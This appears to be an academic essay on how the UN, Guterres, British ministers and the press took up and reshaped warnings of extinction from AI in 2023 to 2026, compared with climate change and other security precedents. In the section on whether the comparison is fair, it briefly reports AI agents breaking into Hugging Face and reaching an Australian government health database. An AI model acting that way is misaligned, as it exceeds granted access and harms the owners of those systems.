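Climate change is the closest parallel to AI, because most of the harm lies in the future and the largest powers cause much of the problem. Britain brought climate change to the Council for the first time in April 2007, and did the same with AI sixteen years later. China and many developing countries objected that the Council was the wrong forum, much as Russia and Brazil did in 2023.

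In a presidential statement of July 2011, Security Council members agreed that climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats" to peace. Ten years later, Ireland and Niger tried to go further with a draft resolution that had 113 co-sponsors. It asked the Secretary-General to report on the security risks of climate change and the Council to consider them in its work on particular conflicts. On 13 December 2021, twelve members voted for it, China abstained, India voted against it, and Russia vetoed it.

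The draft Russia vetoed was mainly a request for information and planning, with no limits on emissions and no sanctions. This suggests that the Council would probably not have agreed on anything substantial about AI in 2023 even if Britain had proposed a text.

The scholar Angela Oels argued in 2012 that talk of climate security had changed security practice more than climate policy. Armies and aid agencies had taken on disaster planning and similar work rather than imposing emergency measures on polluters. Something similar has happened with AI in the Council, where several members have been more interested in using AI to monitor ceasefires than in restricting it.

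| Subject | Text | How members described the danger | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | Resolution 1308, July 2000 | "May pose a risk to stability and security" | Training and voluntary testing for peacekeepers |
| Proliferation of weapons of mass destruction | Resolution 1540, April 2004 | A threat to international peace and security | Binding laws and controls in every state |
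| Climate change | Presidential statement, July 2011 | "May, in the long run, aggravate" existing threats | Background information in UN reports |
| Ebola | Resolution 2177, September 2014 | A threat to international peace and security | Medical help, an end to travel restrictions |
| COVID-19 | Resolution 2532, July 2020 | "Likely to endanger" international peace and security | A pause in armed conflicts |
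| Climate change | Draft resolution, December 2021 | No agreed description, because Russia vetoed the draft | Regular reports and planning |
| AI | None in 2023 | No agreed description | Nothing |

### The Emergency Platform

Guterres had his own emergency plan, which did not depend on the Council. In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, he published a policy brief proposing an Emergency Platform for "complex global shocks", meaning crises that disrupt many countries and many parts of life at once. During COVID-19, the obvious example, governments had responded separately and poorer countries had waited a long time for vaccines.

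Guterres asked the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General standing authority to activate an emergency platform when a shock was severe enough. The Secretary-General would then bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others, and ask them for specific commitments. The platform would close after a limited time, unlike the permanent agency for AI that Guterres spoke about in June. It could not give orders to states.

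His list of possible shocks included pandemics, the release of a dangerous biological agent, large-scale disruption in cyberspace, and unforeseen events. A disaster caused by AI could have fit several of these categories, but a warning about AI would not have, because the platform was for responding to shocks, not preventing them.

The proposal was modest by the standards of Chapter VII, but it would have let the Secretary-General decide, without a vote, that the world was in an emergency. This worried governments protective of their sovereignty or of the General Assembly's role. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, world leaders agreed that the UN should respond better to complex global shocks and recognised that the Secretary-General could convene member states. They did not give him the standing authority he wanted, and instead asked him to consider improvements within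 his existing powers and in consultation with member states.

The negotiators were equally careful about AI. Security Council Report found that an earlier draft of the Pact contained a separate commitment on the misuse of digital technologies, including a call to identify and address the risks of military AI. Negotiators removed that commitment before the summit, though the final text includes a general promise to address the misuse of new technologies.

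### Is the comparison fair to AI?

Someone could object that the UN's failure to use these powers in 2023 proves very little. The signatories of the extinction warnings were mostly worried about systems that did not yet exist, whereas people were already dying in Gaza and West Africa when Guterres and the Council acted. The Council also has a poor record of acting early. In 1985 Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar complained that crises often reached it too late for prevention. The UN failed to stop the genocides in Rwanda and Srebrenica in the 1990s, partly for lack of early warning. From late 2010 UN officials gave the Council monthly "horizon-scanning" briefings on emerging crises, but some governments disliked being discussed, and the briefings ended after 2013. Since the Council could not sustain even these briefings on likely wars, it was very unlikely to declare an emergency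 over a future technology.

The objection explains well why the Council made no Article 39 finding on AI. It explains less well why Guterres did not invoke Article 99 over AI, since that article covers matters that "may" threaten peace and requires only the Secretary-General's opinion. He could consider future threats, and he had already told the Council that AI posed a long-term global risk.

The Council has also occasionally acted before a disaster. According to its own guide, it has identified "potential or generic threats", including the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The strongest example is Resolution 1540 of April 2004, in which members, acting unanimously under Chapter VII, ordered every state to adopt laws and controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. No such group had ever had a nuclear weapon. The Council adopted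 the resolution despite complaints from some governments that fifteen countries were making law for everybody.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 under unusually favourable conditions. The destructive power of nuclear weapons was well known. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown that terrorists would kill thousands of people, and investigators had just exposed the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The permanent members also had little to lose, since they kept their own arsenals and most of the new work fell to other countries. A resolution limiting advanced AI would instead have put the heaviest burden on companies in the United States and China, two of the permanent members. Resolution 1540 shows that the Council can act on a future danger when the evidence is concrete and the powerful states agree, but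 neither condition held for AI in 2023.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states should not wait for such evidence, because the precautionary principle and the right to life already oblige them to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though nobody can say how likely it is. Druzin signed the May 2023 statement, so he is not a neutral observer, and the paper acknowledges that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the principle. If this argument is right, governments cannot justify doing nothing on the grounds that the danger lies in the future. But the duty falls on states and does not specify which measures to take, so it would not oblige any Council member to vote for a particular resolution.

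By 2026 the objection was also weaker, because some of the danger was already present. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council's September meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the meeting took place amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves.

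France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI was a matter for the Council because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". With the United States taking that position, the Council could not adopt a binding measure, whatever the evidence. These incidents also fell far short of the catastrophe the signatories had in mind, so they only partly show how the Council would respond to one. The United States and China reached a narrow bilateral agreement on AI incidents around this time, outside the Council.

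## Did the UN carry the extinction warnings further?

Guterres used no emergency power over AI in 2023, so any effect he had on the extinction warnings came from repeating them. He amplified them only if he gave them a wider audience or more authority. This is harder to establish than what he said, because the warnings were already world news and the British government was also repeating them.

### How the warnings reached Guterres

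On 22 May 2023, eight days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, reporters asked Guterres's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, whether the UN should have a role in the debate on AI. Dujarric said the lack of regulation and safeguards kept Guterres up at night, "especially when it comes to autonomous weapons", according to IPS's *Is There a UN Role in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot?* He did not mention a threat to humanity's existence in the remarks IPS quoted. His deputy, Farhan Haq, had no international conference on AI to announce.

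Three weeks later Guterres told reporters about an existential threat comparable to nuclear war. He did not name the Center for AI Safety's statement, but the nuclear comparison suggests he meant it, and Edith Lederer of the Associated Press raised the scientists' letter a few minutes later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently attended a meeting of Guterres's Senior Management Group with several other experts. Guterres said they had been "seriously discussing these questions", but did not say when they met or what Altman had asked for. Guterres had also listened to other scientists and people from the technology platforms.

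When Altman spoke to the UN's senior managers, Guterres had not yet appointed a scientific advisory board to help him judge what he was hearing. He promised one "in the next few days", with two outside AI specialists and the chief scientists of UN agencies.

These contacts made Guterres, at least in part, an audience for the developers. Altman was travelling the world to argue for an international authority, and Guterres responded publicly that governments must take the warnings seriously and that he favoured an agency like the IAEA. When Joseph Klein of Canada Free Press asked whether he supported the pause that some technology executives wanted, Guterres called it "an interesting idea" but did not think it would solve the problem, because after some pauses "everything goes on the same".

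The audience test also requires that the listener's agreement affect what happens next. No government needed Guterres's approval to regulate AI, and he could not create an agency. At most, Guterres, who had a prominent platform, gave the developers what Balzacq called moral support. The developers stayed in contact with the UN after June. Jack Clark of Anthropic briefed the Security Council, and executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google joined the advisory body.

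### How the press reported him

Guterres had attributed the existential claim to scientists and experts, but some newspapers attributed it to him. *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023), a report in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, said in its first sentence that Guterres had warned that AI "poses a threat to humanity". His sentence crediting the experts came in the fourth paragraph. The report also shortened his remark about a monster nobody could control, dropping his point about human agency. It said that AI was harming UN peacekeeping missions, whereas Guterres had blamed the misuse of digital platforms.

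Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023) ended its headline with "says UN chief". Its first sentence attributed the existential claim to the Secretary-General, and only the second said he was "citing warnings from experts". Someone who read only the headline would have thought the UN itself had judged AI to be as dangerous as nuclear war.

The news agencies were more careful. The German agency dpa's *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells ‘are deafening’*, carried by the Ghana News Agency, quoted the sentence about scientists and experts almost in full. Inquirer's *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023), a Reuters report in a Philippine newspaper, included the developers' alarm but left out the words "existential threat". It said Guterres had backed a proposal "by some artificial intelligence executives", correctly showing that he was following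 them.

Lederer's Associated Press report left out the extinction warning, although she had asked Guterres about the scientists' letter. Fortune published it as *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a ‘monster’ of hate and lies* (Lederer, 2023). Guterres had talked about hate and lies on digital platforms and, separately, about AI that might escape human control. Lederer's first sentence kept the two remarks apart, but the headline combined them.

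Of these five reports, two attributed the claim to Guterres at the start, one credited the experts, and two omitted it. Five reports are too few to show how common each version was, but they do show that the attribution to experts could disappear within hours. That attribution distinguishes an amplifier from a securitizing actor. A reader of the Omani headline would have thought Guterres had made the survival claim himself. If audiences decide whether a securitizing move succeeds, as the Copenhagen School held, then what they heard matters as well as what Guterres said.

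Newspapers treated other politicians the same way. In October 2023 The Independent ended its headline *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* with "Sunak warns", though the British prime minister was reading out the Center for AI Safety's statement. The headline also turned the signatories' call to prioritise AI risk alongside pandemics into a claim that the two risks were equal in size, as Guterres had done in June.

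The press gave less attention to the extinction warning when Guterres spoke to the Security Council in July. AFP's *UN chief warns of AI risks to global peace* (2023) opened with peace and security. The Guardian's *UN Secretary General says malicious use of AI could cause horrific damage*, listed by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre as Milo and Farah (2023), led with malicious use. *UN chief warns of risks of artificial intelligence*, in Bangladesh's Business Standard, began with his call for a race to develop AI for good and then quoted his fears about misuse. Guterres had made these claims in his own voice, so the reports were fairer to him, but they did little to spread the extinction warning, which he had attributed to AI's creators.

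### Who repeated the warnings afterwards

On 22 September 2023 Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, read the whole 30 May sentence to the General Assembly (Dowden, 2023, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*). He used it to answer people who thought such warnings were sensationalist or science fiction, and said governments would ignore "this expert consensus at the peril of all of our citizens".

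Dowden did not mention Guterres, who had addressed the same assembly three days earlier, and credited the warning to "hundreds of AI developers, experts and academics". He exaggerated the agreement among researchers, many of whom disagreed with the warning. He also rejected the pause that some experts had asked for, saying "I do not believe we can hold back the tide". He wanted the coming summit to reach a common understanding of the most extreme risks, including people losing control of machines. Dowden therefore amplified the warning himself, and he gave the signatories' exact words more prominence at the UN than Guterres had.

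Rishi Sunak quoted the sentence again on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), crediting it to leading AI experts. He said that leaders had a responsibility to take such risks seriously, which sounds like Guterres in June. But he also said that some experts thought the danger would never arise and that people need not lose sleep over it. Unlike Dowden, he said there was "a real debate".

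| Date in 2023 | Who repeated the warning | Whom they credited | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June | UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* | "Dozens of leading experts" | A summit and a Security Council briefing |
| 12 June | Guterres | "Scientists and experts" | Advisers, voluntary codes, perhaps an agency |
| 18 July | Guterres | The "creators" of generative AI | Norms, treaties, a new UN body |
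| 22 September | Dowden | "Hundreds of AI developers, experts and academics" | A common understanding of extreme risks |
| 26 October | Sunak | "Hundreds of the world's leading AI experts" | A British safety institute, a global expert panel |

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study how people imagine catastrophic AI, give two examples of the Center for AI Safety's influence, neither involving the UN. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023, and they trace her words directly to the center. They also point to a Californian safety bill that the center helped to draft and the governor vetoed in 2024.

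Guterres did influence campaigners. In June 2023 a post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, under the title *UN Secretary-General recognises existential threat from AI*. The post quoted his opening remarks and called them "a very welcome development" for global coordination. It urged readers to send their proposals to a UN consultation, which accepted papers of about 2,000 words until the end of September. Its title dropped the attribution, as the newspapers had, although the quotation below it included the scientists. A question-and-answer site on AI safety uses the same passage, with the attribution, to answer *Is the UN concerned about existential risk from AI?*

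In an academic paper arguing that states must regulate AI, Druzin and colleagues cite Dowden's speech and Guterres's Davos speech of January 2024 as signs that politicians were "waking up to the gravity of the threat". They present the 30 May sentence as Dowden's own warning. They also write that Guterres wanted leaders to manage the "existential threat" from runaway AI, without mentioning that he said "serious, even existential" and was also describing climate change. Someone who read only their paper would think both men had gone further than they did.

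Nukewatch, an American anti-nuclear group, took up another of Guterres's warnings by reposting The Guardian's *Guterres warns humanity on ‘knife’s edge’ as AI raises nuclear war threat* (2024), about his recorded message to the Arms Control Association. Here he was making the claim himself, but it was that AI makes nuclear war more likely, a different danger from the one the signatories had described.

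### Influence and sequence

Much of what followed Guterres's remarks in June 2023 would have happened without them. Five days earlier, the UK Government's press release had announced the autumn summit and the July meeting of the Security Council, and cited the experts' comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons. Sunak had met the three laboratory heads in May, so a government that could pass laws was already listening to the developers.

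The public had also heard the warning. On the day the statement came out, Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, explained to Fortune's readers how it differed from the earlier pause letter. On 6 June the Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN’s nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023) reported from Abu Dhabi that Altman had spoken of "existential risk". The National, which is based there, reported on Guterres six days later. His remarks did lead to stories in Oman, Ghana and the Philippines, where editors may have found the UN more newsworthy than an American non-profit. This extended the warning's reach, though probably only slightly.

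Guterres's ideas may also have influenced the British less visibly. In October Sunak proposed a global expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the three models Guterres had named to the Council in July. Sunak did not credit him, and the climate panel is an obvious precedent that Ho and colleagues had also cited. Sunak gave his speech the day Guterres launched his own advisory body of experts, so it is difficult to say whether either man was following the other.

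Some later coverage made Guterres look more influential than he was. When he spoke at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, South Africa's eNCA ran the headline *UN chief leads calls for 'united' response to AI threats*. But Britain had convened the summit, and 28 countries had published their agreement the day before.

There is therefore better evidence that the developers influenced the UN than that the UN influenced governments. Guterres used the experts' claim, described his contact with OpenAI, and supported the kind of agency OpenAI had proposed. The British politicians who repeated the extinction warning credited the experts. Even the UN's advisory body cited the Center for AI Safety's statement when it mentioned extinction in 2024.

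### Amplification or dilution

In June 2023, Guterres met most of the criteria for an amplifier of the extinction warnings. He repeated the scientists' claim, attributed it to them, and did not ask for extraordinary measures. He brought the claim to somewhat more people and, for campaigners at least, gave it the UN's authority. But he raised so many other concerns alongside it that parts of his audience barely noticed it.

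Lederer's Associated Press report is the clearest example of this dilution, because it omits the extinction warning and devotes most of its space to the code of conduct for platforms. This was a reasonable summary of the press conference, which Guterres had called to present a policy brief with principles for that code. He had also told reporters not to let the warning distract them from present harms, and the report's emphasis was in line with that request. His later speeches discussed AI alongside inequality, jobs and the UN's development goals, and by 2026 he was using "existential" to describe inequality as well as AI.

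Critics of the extinction warnings had the opposite worry, that such talk would crowd out everything else. Computer Weekly reported that a panel of experts at the Royal Society in London on 25 October 2023 complained that the recent emphasis on existential risk had taken attention away from harms already happening. The panel included Ben Brooks, head of policy at Stability AI, a company that builds image generators and might prefer that regulators not focus on the most powerful models. Bareis and colleagues report the same objection to proposed laws in the United States.

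Warnings about extinction did not crowd out discussion of present harms at the UN. The advisory body spent pages on children's rights and disinformation but only a clause on extinction. Guterres did far more to tone down the extinction warning than to let it dominate.

There is a good case for this dilution. Most of the UN's 193 members had no advanced AI companies and had more immediate worries. A Secretary-General who talked only about extinction would have looked like a spokesman for Silicon Valley. Raising the warning alongside subjects that mattered to these members may have made it easier for their diplomats to listen. But it also let governments respond by agreeing on disinformation and access to AI instead, and many did. If he had wanted a decision about extinction, he would have needed to ask for one separately, much as he asked for a ceasefire in Gaza.

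### What scholars say about alarm

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the May statement as a securitizing move based on threat, because the signatories named extinction and compared AI with nuclear war, a danger governments have met with exceptional measures. The statement falls short of the strict standard because it proposes no measure. They also see the UN's place differently, describing scientists and technical experts as securitizing actors who use their expertise to engage "functional actors such as national governments and multilateral organizations".

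That label does not suit Guterres very well. The developers were trying to persuade governments and international bodies, so these are closer to an audience than to the polluting company of the 1998 theory. Floyd's revised version of the term fits Guterres better but implies more commitment than he showed in June 2023. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts, so they did not test their description on the UN's own documents.

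Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mainly conclude that governments will cooperate better if they manage AI as a risk, through ordinary policy, than if they treat it as a threat. They take much of the argument from Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied earlier attempts to treat threats to humanity as security matters. Sears found that great powers can agree when they think about humanity's survival, but usually put their own power first when national security dominates. Alarm about AI could then make things worse, because a government convinced that AI will decide the balance of power has reason to spend more on it and take less care. In an extreme case, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest, it might attack a rival's data centres to stop the rival from gaining an unbeatable lead.

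They cite a 2024 recommendation to the US Congress as an example of alarm leading to a race. A commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to speed up the development of AI as capable as people.

They also explain how alarm can help. States first gave up biological weapons out of national self-interest, they write, and only later negotiated the treaty banning them. If the United States made its AI companies protect their models from Chinese theft, terrorists would also find the models harder to steal. They think an agency that registered, monitored and controlled all AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. If they are right, Guterres wanted an IAEA for AI without the alarm that could have produced it. But their claim seems too strong for a national agency, because drug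 regulators already register and monitor medicines routinely. It is more plausible for an international agency, since the IAEA itself owes a great deal to fear of the bomb.

The dispute depends largely on whom governments come to fear. Guterres described AI as a danger to humanity without naming an enemy, the kind of alarm that Sears's findings favour. Dowden raised both kinds of alarm in one speech, quoting the extinction warning but also saying that the "starting gun" had been fired on a global race between companies and countries. His government still invited China to Bletchley Park, and Sunak defended the invitation by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. In this case, then, alarm about a shared danger helped bring rivals together.

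The UN later chose the calm approach that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend, with a scientific panel and a dialogue, and the United States still rejected global governance of AI in 2026. It might have done so whatever tone Guterres had taken, so the UN's experience does not settle the matter. The United States and China reached their narrow agreement on AI incidents after AI agents had broken into real systems, which suggests that incidents may influence governments more than speeches do.

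Guo and Zhang raise another difficulty for anyone who wants to warn every government at once. They measured which words appear within 15 words of one another more often than expected by chance in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China. The word most closely linked to "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things.

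The word counts in laws and policies suggest that governments at the UN may agree on AI safety while disagreeing about what it means. Guterres's general language made this more likely, since almost any government could support "guardrails". But word counts do not show what officials think about extinction, and European product rules would mention health in any case.

Bareis and colleagues doubt that the warnings deserved much amplification. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, some of which assumed that machines would become conscious. They want attention to shift from the worst possible outcome to how companies and societies build and use AI now. They searched for papers in September 2024 and excluded books, blogs and other writing without peer review, where they acknowledge most of this debate takes place. Their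 criticism is therefore fairer as a judgment of the journal papers than of the whole case for concern, and the UN panel's findings on loss of control came later.

### The human rights chief in 2026

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that, like "industry insiders", he was worried that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. Nine days later, Guterres listed AI among three existential threats. Türk cited the industry's concerns, as Guterres had earlier, but also said he shared them. The Reuters headline, *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (Farge, 2026), therefore fairly attributed the warning to him, whereas some headlines in June 2023 had unfairly attributed the industry's warning to Guterres.

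He still credited people in the industry, although by then the UN had a scientific panel that had warned of catastrophic outcomes. Citing insiders may have suited his purpose better, since he planned to urge the companies in the following days to reduce the risks, and executives would find it hard to dismiss warnings from their own colleagues.

Türk endorsed the claim about survival as well as repeating it. He also called for "an all-out effort to put cast iron guarantees in place" on the safety and security of AI "before it is too late". The UN panel had found two months earlier that nobody could scientifically guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, so a literal guarantee would have required companies to withdraw many of their products. He probably meant strong safeguards, since he asked for an effort and did not call for a ban or a halt. His office, like Guterres's, has no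 power to impose either.
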